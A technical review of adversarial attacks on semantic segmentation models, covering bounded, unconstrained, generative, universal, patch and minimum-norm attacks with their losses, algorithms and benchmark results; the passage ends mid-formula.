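# Unconstrained, universal and patch attacks on semantic segmentation models

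## What may an attacker change in an image that a model segments?

Semantic segmentation assigns one class label to each pixel of an image. Given a street photograph, a segmentation model returns a map of the same size that labels each pixel as, for example, road, car or pedestrian. Engineers use such maps in automated driving, video surveillance and medical imaging. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image that makes the model assign wrong labels. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label, and extended them to segmentation in 2017.

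Most robustness research on segmentation lets the attacker change every pixel, but only within a small fixed limit. Real attackers may face different constraints. Someone who pastes a poster on a wall changes a small part of the scene completely but nothing else. Someone who tampers with a camera may have to add the same noise to every frame, without knowing what the next frame will show. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as success, and a robustness figure means little without one.

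### Scoring a segmentation

For each pixel, a segmentation model computes one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the pixel's $K$ logits into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that sum to one. Below, $p_y$ is the probability of the pixel's true class $y$.

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that receive the correct label. The other standard score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), counts every class equally, however few pixels it has. Each class's score is the number of its pixels labelled correctly divided by the number of pixels that either belong to the class or are predicted to, and mIoU is the average of these scores. If a model labels every pixel as road in an image with 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, its pixel accuracy is 90%, but its mIoU is 45%, the average of 90/100 for road and 0/10 for pedestrian.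 An attack that erased pedestrians from the predicted labels for such an image would lower pixel accuracy by at most ten points.

Researchers usually pool the pixel counts of the whole test set before they divide, which is awkward for an attacker who works on one image at a time. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, get round this with an upper bound. For a class $s$,

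$$\mathrm{IoU}_s=\frac{C_s}{N_s+W_s}\;\le\;\frac{C_s}{N_s},$$

where $N_s$ counts all pixels that truly belong to class $s$, $C_s$ those among them with the right label, and $W_s$ the pixels of other classes that wrongly carry label $s$. The right-hand side is the accuracy within class $s$. It splits into a sum over images, so an attacker can push it down image by image, giving each pixel a weight of one over the size of its class. In the road example the bound is 50%, against a true mIoU of 45%.

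### A small change to every pixel

Nearly every attack in this literature is an optimisation over a permitted set of images $S(x)$ around the original image $x$:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}\ \sum_{a}\mathcal L\big(f(x')_a,\,y_a\big).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $a$ indexes the pixels, and $\mathcal L$ is a loss that grows as the prediction for a pixel moves away from its true label. This loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which training minimizes.

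An l-infinity-bounded attack permits every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$S(x)=\{x'\in[0,1]^D:\ \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Papers write $\varepsilon$ as a fraction of 255 because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change each value by at most 8.

The standard algorithm for this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the original image plus random noise within the budget, then repeats

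$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal L)\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so each value moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips any value that has left the permitted range. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a budget of 8/255, a step of 0.01 and up to 100 iterations. A single large step of this kind is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

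The attack above is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the adversary chooses the map that the model should return and minimises the loss between the model's output and that map. Croce and colleagues show an example at 2/255 in which targeting the single class "grass" or "sky" completely changes an ordinarily trained model's segmentation of a scene.

PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the gradient and therefore the model's parameters. A black-box attacker has no such access and may, for example, build the altered image on another model and hope that it also fools the attacked one (cross-model transfer). Testing a defence only with gradient-based attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Some defences only make the gradient useless (gradient masking), so these attacks fail even though the model is still easy to fool by other means. For this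 reason, Croce and colleagues list the lack of a strong black-box attack among the limits of their evaluation.

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images so that it learns to label them correctly. This is slow because each training step includes an attack. With $k$ attack iterations per step, training takes about $k+1$ times as long as ordinary training.

### The other permitted sets

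An unconstrained attack has no bound on the change, so $S(x)=[0,1]^D$ and any image is allowed. The attacker could succeed trivially by substituting a photograph of something else. Unconstrained attack algorithms instead start from the original image and stop once enough pixels are misclassified, and they are judged by how much the image has changed by then.

A minimum-norm attack turns the problem around. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, write it as

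$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{k,i}\neq y_i\ \text{ for every pixel } i,$$

with $x+\delta$ still a valid image. In practice they accept 99% of the pixels as success. A bounded attack fixes the size of the change and reports the damage; a minimum-norm attack fixes the damage and reports the size. For a perfect attacker these would be two readings of one curve, the lowest accuracy reachable at each size. Real attackers are imperfect, and published figures of the two kinds do not convert into each other.

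An unrestricted attack produces a new, realistic image. One can write the permitted set as $S=\{g(y,z)\}$, where $g$ is an image generator, $y$ is the label map that the scene should have, and $z$ is the settings the attacker may vary. The attack doesn't need an original image, so the new image must be realistic rather than within a set distance of an original. The labels become the weak point, because the attack counts only if the image shows what $y$ describes.

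A universal perturbation is one noise pattern $\Xi$ that the attacker adds unchanged to every image. The attacker optimises it on $m$ training images,

$$\max_{\Xi}\ \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\sum_a\mathcal L\big(f(x^{(k)}+\Xi)_a,\,y^{(k)}_a\big),$$

and success means that it also works on images outside that set.

An adversarial patch is a visible change of any strength within a small region. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the permitted images are

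$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot p,\qquad p\in[0,1]^D,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a patch that has to work in front of a camera, the attacker averages the loss over random positions, scales and lighting, a procedure called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Attacks are named for how large the change is, where it lies, or whether the attacker fits it to one image. Every attack can be described in all three ways, so the categories overlap. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) introduced universal perturbations for this task in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*. They clipped every entry of the pattern to a fixed $\varepsilon$, so their attack is both universal and l-infinity-bounded. A patch can also be universal if the same print has to work in many scenes.

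The overlap matters for reading the literature. Croce and colleagues set seven papers apart from the l-infinity-bounded work as "unconstrained, universal and patch attacks":

- Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, whose algorithm DAG (Dense Adversary Generation) adds up gradients until enough pixels are wrong
- Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017), *Houdini*, an attack through a substitute loss
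- Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), *Generalizable Data-Free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*
- Shen, Mao and colleagues (2019), *AdvSPADE*, on unrestricted attacks
- Kang, Song and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Attacks for Image Segmentation on Multiple Lightweight Models*, on universal perturbations
- Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, on digital and printed patches
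- the minimum-norm attack of Rony and colleagues

Unconstrained, universal and patch attacks are more a miscellaneous group than a class. Rony and colleagues point out that Houdini works within an l-infinity budget, and their own attack measures its perturbations in the same norm. Metzen's universal perturbations are grouped separately, with the l-infinity-bounded attacks.

If one set of permitted changes lies inside another, a model that is robust to the larger set is also robust to the smaller one. For example, if no change of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel can alter the labels of an image, then no universal perturbation of that size can either. A patch that turns a dark pixel white falls outside the l-infinity set, so experiments are needed to determine whether a model that is robust to small changes across the whole image also resists a large change in one part of it (cross-threat robustness).

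### Why many pixels are harder to flip than one

An attacker has one output to change in a classifier but one per pixel in a segmentation model. Rony and colleagues count more than two million misclassification constraints for a single image of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes at 2048 by 1024 pixels. Computing one gradient through a large model at that resolution took about 22 GiB of memory.

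The attacker also cannot choose a change for each output pixel separately, because each output depends on a wide area of the image and these areas overlap. Metzen and colleagues noticed that the loss gradient for one pixel may point in the opposite direction to the gradient for another. In a targeted attack, raising the model's confidence on a pixel that already has its target class can then undo progress on a pixel that has yet to change. To prevent this, they set the loss to zero for every pixel that the model already assigned to its target class with a confidence above 0.75.

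In untargeted attacks the cross-entropy makes this competition lopsided. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k$, minus 1 if $k$ is the true class. The squared length of that gradient is $(1-p_y)^2$ plus the squares of the other probabilities. Those probabilities sum to $1-p_y$, so their squares sum to at least $(1-p_y)^2/(K-1)$ and at most $1-p_y$. That gives the bound of Croce and colleagues:

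$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2\ \le\ \|\nabla_u\mathcal L_{CE}\|_2^2\ \le\ (1-p_y)^2+1-p_y.$$

Both ends rise as $p_y$ falls towards zero. With the 21 classes of Pascal VOC (20 kinds of object and a background), a pixel that the model labels correctly with probability 0.99 has a gradient no longer than about 0.10. A pixel that is already lost, with $p_y=0.01$, has one of at least 1.01. The lost pixel pulls ten times as hard on the next step, although the attacker has nothing more to gain from it. (How strongly each logit responds to the image also matters, so the ratio describes the loss and not the whole gradient.)

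The loss can therefore rise without any more pixels being misclassified. Lowering $p_y$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 on a pixel that is already misclassified adds 4.6 to the total loss. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.4 on a correctly classified pixel, with a rival class at 0.6, causes a new error but adds only 0.8. Gu and colleagues tracked the loss from correctly classified and misclassified pixels separately during attacks on an adversarially trained model, and found that the misclassified pixels accounted for most of the loss.

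### Moving the weight to pixels that are still correct

SegPGD, the attack of Gu and colleagues, splits the pixels at each iteration into those the model still classifies correctly and those it already misclassifies, and weights their losses by $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Ignoring the misclassified pixels, with $\lambda=0$, works poorly because some of them return to the correct label. SegPGD therefore increases $\lambda$ over the $T$ iterations as $\lambda(t)=(t-1)/2T$, from zero to almost one half, the value at which the two groups count equally. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper's *CosPGD* (2023) replaces the hard split with a smooth one. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the model's output and the true label, which shrinks as the model becomes confidently wrong.

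Croce and colleagues changed the loss, and attacked with three different ones. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prediction and the true label. Its gradient vanishes as $p_y$, the predicted probability of the true label, goes to zero, so pixels that are already confidently misclassified stop influencing the attack. The same property would be a defect when attacking a classifier, because a confident prediction that needed to change would yield no gradient. The second loss is cross-entropy with misclassified pixels masked out, and the third adds class weights to target mIoU. Each loss is optimized with 300 iterations of APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. The run starts with twice the permitted budget, drops to one and a half times, and finishes at $\varepsilon$, because a search confined to the final budget sometimes got stuck. The Segmentation Ensemble Attack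 (SEA) combines the three attacks and keeps the result that is worst for the model.

The three losses differ in how much they lower accuracy and mIoU, so which attack is stronger depends on the score used. On a robust Pascal VOC model at 12/255, the plain mask left 31.5% accuracy and 10.3% mIoU, while the class-weighted mask left 36.9% accuracy and 6.7% mIoU.

Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, made the choice of pixels adjustable. Their loss is

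$$\mathcal L_q=\frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q},$$

and its gradient is that of the cross-entropy times $p_y^{1-q}$. Going by the lower bound on its length, the gradient peaks at $p_y=(1-q)/(2-q)$. The attack sweeps $q$ from $-2$ to 1, which moves the peak from 0.75 down to zero: it works first on pixels the model gets right with some confidence, and ends as ordinary cross-entropy. Over 21 combinations of dataset, model and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank among six attacks, 1.38 for accuracy and 1.57 for mIoU.

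Some attacks prioritize less confident pixels. Maag and Fischer (2024), in *Uncertainty-Weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, put more weight on pixels that are easy to perturb. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) likewise starts from correct pixels of low confidence, then spreads to more stable ones. Matyasko's comparison includes neither attack, so which order works better is still unsettled.

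It also matters who optimises what. Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD with plain PGD, and their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget. Matyasko and colleagues gave every attack the same APGD treatment. Both report results for the robust Pascal VOC model at 12/255, with the following pixel accuracy left after the attack:

| Attack | SegPGD and CosPGD on plain PGD (%) | All attacks on APGD (%) |
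|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 45.3 | 35.9 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 | 34.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| TsallisPGD | – | 30.7 |
| SEA, three runs together | 28.1 | – |

CosPGD gains 22 points with the better optimiser and overtakes the Jensen-Shannon loss, so much of the margin in the first column came from the search procedure. Reweighting still matters a lot, as the plain cross-entropy results show, and SEA's three runs still beat TsallisPGD's single run. At 4/255, all the attacks run with APGD leave between 88.7% and 89.2%, which suggests but does not prove that a stronger attack would find little more at that size.

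Weak attacks have made segmentation models look more robust than they are. DDC-AT, a 2021 adversarial training method, looked robust until Gu and colleagues ran PGD for 100 iterations and cut one of its Pascal VOC models to 10.5% mIoU at 8/255. Croce and colleagues then cut a DDC-AT model to 0.2% accuracy at only 2/255. They also trained their own model adversarially, starting from the weights of a robust image classifier. It keeps 71.7% accuracy and 34.6% mIoU under SEA at 8/255. Such figures are upper limits on robustness, since a better attack could lower them.

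## How do attacks with no fixed limit mislead every pixel?

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), one of the first attacks on segmentation models, had no budget at all. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, designed it for both of the tasks in their title. (In object detection a model draws boxes around objects, and DAG treats each candidate box as it treats a pixel in segmentation.)

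### The steps of Dense Adversary Generation

The attacker first draws a random permutation $\pi$ of the classes that leaves no class in place. If $\pi$ sends dog to train, the attack pushes all the dog pixels in that image towards train. Each image gets a new draw. With $f(x)_{k,a}$ for the logit of class $k$ at pixel $a$, the loss is

$$L(x)=\sum_a\big[f(x)_{y_a,a}-f(x)_{\pi(y_a),a}\big],$$

the lead of the true class over the chosen wrong class, summed over pixels. The attacker wants this number as low as possible and repeats four steps:

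1. Run the model on the current image $x^t$ and collect the active set $A_t$, the pixels that still have their correct label.
2. Compute the direction that helps the wrong classes against the true ones on those pixels only, $r^t=\sum_{a\in A_t}\nabla_x\big[f(x^t)_{\pi(y_a),a}-f(x^t)_{y_a,a}\big]$.
3. Rescale $r^t$ so that its largest entry is 0.5, on the scale where colour values run from 0 to 255.
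4. Add the result to the image.

The loop ends when the active set is empty or after 200 iterations. A pixel leaves the active set as soon as it has any wrong label, so $\pi$ only supplies a direction to push in. For example, a dog pixel leaves the set whether it is labeled sofa or train.

DAG therefore already used the mask that Croce and colleagues later applied to the cross-entropy, but it weights the remaining pixels differently. The gradient of its loss with respect to a pixel's logits is 1 for the true class and −1 for the chosen wrong class, whatever the model's confidence. A pixel that the model labels correctly with probability 0.99 counts as much as one at 0.51, whereas under cross-entropy it would hardly count. If an ignored pixel becomes correct again, DAG returns it to the active set at the next iteration, but nothing in the algorithm prevents the oscillation that Croce and colleagues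 see as the danger of such masks.

The third step keeps the gradient's proportions, unlike PGD's sign step. The most influential value in the whole image moves by half a level, and the others move by less.

### Damage and size

Xie and colleagues attacked fully convolutional networks (FCNs), an early segmentation design, on 736 images. FCN-VGG, built on the image classifier VGG-16, fell from 65.49% mIoU to 4.09%. The weaker FCN-Alex fell from 48.04% to 3.98%.

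As a control, they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation at random and added the result to the image. FCN-VGG then scored 65.47% and FCN-Alex 48.04%, practically the same as on clean images. A shuffled perturbation contains the same values as the original, so these networks easily tolerate noise of that size, and the damage must come from how the attack arranges it. But shuffling destroys both the fine texture of the noise and its alignment with the objects in the picture, so the experiment can't show which of them the attack needs.

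The remaining 4% probably comes from background pixels, which Xie and colleagues left unchanged when they generated the attack, to keep the implementation simple. A model that labelled all the background correctly and everything else wrongly would score zero on 20 of Pascal VOC's 21 classes and at most 100% on background, for an mIoU of at most 1/21, or 4.8%. So DAG probably misled almost all the object pixels, which were the only ones it attacked.

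Croce and colleagues reject the common practice of leaving the background out of training and scoring. They call it unrealistic for an attacker to modify only non-background pixels, and conclude that a model must be robust on all pixels, whatever their true label. They train their own models with a background class, with little loss of ordinary performance. A model that sees a pedestrian on an empty pavement has also made an error, and an attack that spares the background doesn't measure how easily an attacker can cause one.

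Each step of DAG changes a colour value by at most half a level, so $m$ iterations can change it by at most $m/2$ levels. At the cap of 200 iterations, that allows a change of 100 levels out of 255, which would visibly ruin a photograph. But runs averaged only 31.78 iterations for FCN-Alex and 54.02 for FCN-VGG, so the largest change per image averaged at most about 16 and 27 levels, respectively. Under 1% of images failed to converge before the cap.

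Even these bounds are loose, because a value reaches them only if it takes the full half-level step in the same direction every time. In the example that Xie and colleagues print, every colour channel changes by less than 10 levels, close to the limit of 8/255 common in bounded attacks. Across the test set, they report an average root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.0026 of the full range for FCN-Alex and 0.0029 for FCN-VGG. Their formula adds up the three colour channels of a pixel, so a single colour value typically moved by about 0.4 of a level. Saving the image in an ordinary file, which stores whole numbers, would round many of these changes away, and a practical attacker would have to allow for that.

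DAG's changes to the image were not large, even though the attack sets no limit on their size. DAG does nothing to keep them small, however, and the minimum-norm attack of Rony and colleagues later succeeded with much smaller changes.

An attacker can also pick the wrong labels instead of drawing them at random. Xie and colleagues made the predicted regions spell "ICCV" and "2017" (the paper's conference and year) and form circles, squares and stripes. They also added a perturbation for each of two networks into one, which made FCN-Alex output "ICCV" and FCN-VGG output "2017" for the same picture. The letters came out somewhat jagged. Combining the perturbations works because noise built for one of these architectures barely affects the other, which also makes DAG a weak attack on most models the attacker has not seen.

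### Houdini and the score itself

DAG works pixel by pixel, while benchmarks usually rank models by IoU. An attacker can't lower IoU directly by following its gradient, because IoU depends on the image only through the predicted labels. A tiny change to the image shifts the logits but usually flips no label, so the gradient of IoU is zero except where a label flips and IoU jumps.

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a substitute loss for measures of this kind, and tested it on speech recognition and human pose estimation as well as on segmentation. Let $g(x,y)$ be the score the network gives to an output $y$, let $\hat y$ be the output with the highest score, which is the one the network predicts, and let $\ell(\hat y,y)$ be the task loss, for example one minus the IoU. The Houdini loss is

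$$\bar\ell_H=\Pr_{\gamma\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\,\big]\cdot\ell(\hat y,y),$$

where $\gamma$ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution.

The first factor is a smooth function of how far the predicted output's score exceeds the correct one's. Since the prediction has the highest score, the difference $\delta=g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)$ is never positive, so a standard normal draw exceeds it at least half the time. The Houdini loss therefore lies between half the task loss and the full task loss, and it approaches the full value as the wrong output's score rises further above the correct one's. Cisse and colleagues stress this last property because the usual training losses for these tasks are not tied to the final measure in this way.

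The gradient with respect to the two scores is

$$\frac{\partial\bar\ell_H}{\partial g(x,\hat y)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\delta^2/2}\,\ell(\hat y,y)=-\frac{\partial\bar\ell_H}{\partial g(x,y)}.$$

The task loss appears only as a factor, so the attacker needs its value but not its derivative. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the scores down to the image. The exponential concentrates the attack on near-ties, since at $\delta=-3$ its value is 1% of its peak. If the prediction is entirely correct, $\hat y=y$ and the task loss is zero, so the attack has no gradient to follow. Cisse and colleagues start it by replacing $y$ with another output, such as the one with the second-highest score. In a targeted attack, $y$ is the map that the attacker wants.

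They tested the loss on Dilation10, a segmentation model for Cityscapes, and compared it with the negative log-likelihood, another name for the cross-entropy. The sizes below are root-mean-square changes:

| Attack | Loss | Size when mIoU has halved | Size at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Log-likelihood | 0.0037 | 0.0117 |
| Untargeted | Houdini | 0.0026 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted | Log-likelihood | 0.0074 | 0.0389 |
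| Targeted | Houdini | 0.0054 | 0.0392 |

In the untargeted attack, Houdini needed about 30% less noise than the other loss to halve the mIoU. This comparison is fair because it measures both losses at the same drop in mIoU. The last column is harder to interpret because the runs ended at convergence or after 300 iterations, possibly at different mIoU. In that column, Houdini no longer had an advantage for targeted attacks. The targeted attacks showed how much control an attacker has. Cisse and colleagues made the model return the label map of a different street and, in another case, the outline of a cartoon minion.

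It is less clear how much of the gain comes from targeting IoU. In their pose-estimation attack, Cisse and colleagues divide each gradient by its length before taking a step. If the segmentation attack does the same, and the task loss enters as one number for the whole image, the division cancels the task loss. The direction of the step would then depend entirely on the weighting of near-ties, which would make Houdini similar to later reweighted losses. An experiment with the same exponential but a constant task loss would separate the two effects. Neither Croce and colleagues nor Matyasko and colleagues included Houdini in their comparisons, so we also don't know how it ranks against newer losses. Houdini also lowers the IoU of one image at a time, not the pooled mIoU.

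Houdini's formal definition includes a norm budget, but its segmentation experiments resemble DAG's in that Cisse and colleagues let the attack run and reported the size of the change.

### Scenes that never existed

Both attacks make small changes to a photograph that people have already labelled. Changing pixels by a few levels can't turn a road into a river, so the old labels still hold for the altered image. *AdvSPADE* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2019) instead had a neural network draw the whole scene, without requiring the result to stay close to a photograph.

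Their method modifies SPADE, an image generator that turns a label map into a realistic picture. SPADE is a conditional generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. The generator $G$ produces an image from a label map $y$ and a random vector $z$, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. At each stage, the generator rescales its internal values position by position, using factors computed from the label map, to preserve the layout in the finished image. An encoder derives $z$ from a real photograph and random noise. One label map can therefore produce many scenes with the same layout but different colours and textures.

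AdvSPADE adds one term to the generator's training loss. Each generated image passes through the attacked segmentation model $S$, whose weights stay fixed, and the new term is

$$\mathcal L_{ATK}=-\,\mathbb E_z\,\log \mathrm{Dice}\big(S(G(z\,|\,y)),\,y\big).$$

The Dice loss is small when the predicted regions overlap well with those in $y$. Minimising $\mathcal L_{ATK}$ makes the Dice loss large, so the generator learns to generate scenes for which the model's output disagrees with the label map. To constrain the generator, the discriminator penalises unrealistic images, and two further terms compare the generated scene with the real photograph for the label map, using features from the discriminator and from a pretrained VGG classifier. After training, producing a new adversarial scene takes a single pass through the generator, with no gradient steps.

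Shen and colleagues trained one generator against DRN-105, a Cityscapes model, and another against UPerNet-101, a model for ADE20K, which has 150 classes of indoor and outdoor scenes. They counted an image as a success if the model mislabeled more than 95% of its pixels. For comparison, they also generated scenes with the ordinary SPADE and attacked those with PGD. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

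| Attack on generated scenes | Cityscapes success (%) | Cityscapes mIoU (%) | Cityscapes FID | ADE20K success (%) | ADE20K mIoU (%) | ADE20K FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.0 | 62.9 | – | 40.3 | 33.9 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0 | 28.7 | 64.0 | 2.8 | 18.1 | 34.9 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 69.2 | 24.2 | 2.2 | 62.3 |
| PGD, 32/255 | 47.2 | 0.9 | 90.0 | 44.1 | 0.7 | 113.6 |
| AdvSPADE | 84.4 | 1.0 | 67.3 | 57.7 | 1.1 | 53.5 |

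AdvSPADE has a clearly higher success rate, but PGD at 32/255 lowers mIoU slightly more. The two scores can differ this much because an image counts as a success only if at least 95% of its pixels are misclassified. With an mIoU of 0.9% over 19 classes, one class can still have an IoU of 17%. If that class is road, which fills much of a street scene, more than 5% of the pixels stay correct in many images, and those images don't count as successes.

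Shen and colleagues argue that PGD needs conspicuous noise to do as much damage as their AdvSPADE scenes. This holds at a perturbation limit of 32/255, but at 8/255 on Cityscapes, PGD already reduced mIoU to 2.2% with an FID of 69.2, only slightly worse than AdvSPADE's 67.3.

The PGD baseline was also weak, because its rule for the number of iterations gives only two at 1/255 and ten at 8/255. The belief that motivated AdvSPADE, that segmentation models are inherently robust to bounded attacks, has not held up. With 300 iterations per run and better losses, Croce and colleagues cut an ordinarily trained Pascal VOC model to 4.9% accuracy and 0.6% mIoU at 1/255. An attacker with access to an ordinary model therefore doesn't need a scene generator to break it. Generated scenes are still interesting because they could expose failures on plausible images far from any photograph in the test set.

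### Without a limit, what are the correct labels?

AdvSPADE formally defines success using an oracle that labels every pixel of any realistic image correctly. No such oracle exists, so the experiments instead use the label map $y$ that was given to the generator. The model's output can then disagree with $y$ either because the model mislabels a scene that really shows $y$, or because the generator draws something else and the model labels it correctly. For example, if the map has sky in one corner and the generator draws a wall there, "building" is the correct label, but the attack term rewards it as an error.

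Only the generator's training keeps the picture faithful to the map, and the attack term works against that training. However, an ablation by Shen and colleagues suggests that the attack does not simply trade fidelity for success. When they removed either of the two terms that compare the scene with a real photograph, FID on Cityscapes rose to about 80, as expected, but the success rate also fell from 84% to under 58%. If the attack succeeded mainly by drawing the wrong things, a less constrained generator should have succeeded more often.

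Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also judged whether generated images matched the label maps shown beside them. Half of the pairs matched. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority was right for 94.4% of the Cityscapes pairs and 98.0% of the ADE20K pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second test, workers saw a label map with one scene from AdvSPADE and one from the ordinary SPADE and chose the scene that fitted the map better. They chose the AdvSPADE scene 68.4% of the time on Cityscapes and 75.2% on ADE20K.

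These answers make it unlikely that the generated images were unrelated to their maps, but they are weak evidence about individual pixels. A worker can reject a mismatched map because the buildings are on the wrong side of the street, without noticing that a distant pedestrian is missing or that a kerb has moved. The task was probably even easier on ADE20K, where the wrong map may show a bedroom and the image a beach. Shen and colleagues considered having workers segment the images pixel by pixel, but rejected this as too slow.

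Other segmentation models provide a rough check on whether the generated scenes still show what their label maps describe. If they do, a model that played no part in training the generator should segment much of each scene correctly. On Cityscapes, four such models scored roughly 15 to 20 points of mIoU lower than on ordinary SPADE scenes, but still well above the attacked model's 1%. On ADE20K, four others fell from 32–41% to 8–11%. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack transfers strongly between models. The results would look much the same if the ADE20K generator had stopped drawing some of what the maps specified. Its attack term was weighted seven times as heavily as the Cityscapes generator's, and its FID worsened far more, from 33.9 to 53.5, although it also trained for only half the usual number of epochs. Testing on other models can't separate these explanations,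 because the models may share the same weaknesses.

How much a faulty map matters depends on how many of its pixels are wrong. Suppose the generator draws the wrong thing on a share $q$ of the pixels. If the model's output disagrees with the map on 95% of pixels, it disagrees with the actual scene on at least $95\%-q$. With $q$ at 10%, the model is still wrong on at least 85% of pixels, which is a severe failure even if it no longer meets the paper's threshold. The same share can affect mIoU much more, because small classes such as traffic signs may lie entirely within the misdrawn pixels, and each class counts as much as road.

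Unrestricted attacks on image classifiers raise the same problem in a simpler form. *AdvDiff* (2023) uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise over many steps, and introduces the attack gradually during those steps. The paper claims that this method rarely produces "flipped-label" examples, in which the generated object has become a member of another class. A person can check this for a classifier by glancing at each image, but segmentation requires checking the whole scene, because a generated street can have a flipped label in one corner and correct labels everywhere else.

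Attacks on segmentation models have since begun to use diffusion models too. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) attacks models that segment range images, whose pixels record a laser scanner's distance readings instead of colours. At each denoising step, the gradient of a segmentation loss can steer the scene towards one that the model mislabels, and the attacker sets how strongly. The method produces smoother scenes than FGSM or SegPGD, without their high-frequency artefacts, and in some settings its scenes fool other models more often. However, the gradients are less reliable because the segmentation model wasn't trained on the noisy, half-finished scenes it has to process. The paper proposes training a separate model on noisy range images to address this.

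Better gradients would strengthen the attack but wouldn't make the labels more certain. An evaluator could check the labels without annotating whole images by picking one random pixel in each of 1,000 generated colour scenes and asking people what is there. If the generator had misdrawn 5% of pixels, that sample would estimate the share to within about 1.4 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Range images would need annotators who can read laser data.

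## How small a change is enough?

A generated scene has no original to compare it with, but an attack that starts from a photograph can be measured by how much it changes the image. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change to each image that ruins the segmentation, which usually means mislabelling 99% of the pixels.

Finding the smallest change that fools a model is harder than attacking it at one fixed budget, because the result shows which budgets are large enough for an attack to succeed. Rony, Granger and colleagues noted this in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a paper on image classifiers.

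### From minimal norms to a robustness curve

Suppose that five images have minimal norms of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 6, in levels out of 255. The robustness curve gives, for each budget $\varepsilon$, the share of images whose minimal norm is larger than $\varepsilon$:

| Budget (levels) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images still robust (%) | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The curve crosses 50% at the median norm, 0.4, and the area under it is the mean, 1.56. If an attack fails on the fifth image, Rony and colleagues record the largest possible change, 255, for that image, which raises the mean to 51.4 but leaves the median at 0.4. A low median with a high mean therefore indicates that an attack works well on some images and fails on others.

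A real attack may miss the smallest change that works, so the measured curve can only lie on or above the true one.

### One constraint for every pixel

ALMA prox, the attack of Rony and colleagues, extends an earlier attack on classifiers called ALMA (Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks). ALMA has a single condition to meet, that the image's label is wrong. ALMA prox has one for each pixel, $d_i<0$, with

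$$d_i=\frac{z_y-\max_{k\neq y}z_k}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

$z$ holds the pixel's logits, $y$ is its true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, $d_i$ is 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves $d_i$ unchanged. Without the division, extreme logits could mask the model's gradients.

The simplest way to combine such a condition with the norm is a penalty method. The attacker adds a penalty for violating the condition and tries different weights for it until one gives a small change that works. With one condition this takes a binary search, but nobody can search for two million weights that way. An augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weights during the attack. ALMA prox gives each pixel a multiplier $\mu_i$, which is its current weight, and a penalty parameter $\rho_i$, which controls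 how steeply the penalty rises. It then minimises

$$\|\delta\|_\infty+\sum_i m_i\,P(w\,d_i,\rho_i,\mu_i)$$

over all changes $\delta$ that leave a valid image. The mask $m_i$ is 0 for pixels to ignore and 1 for the rest, $w$ is a common scaling factor, and the penalty is

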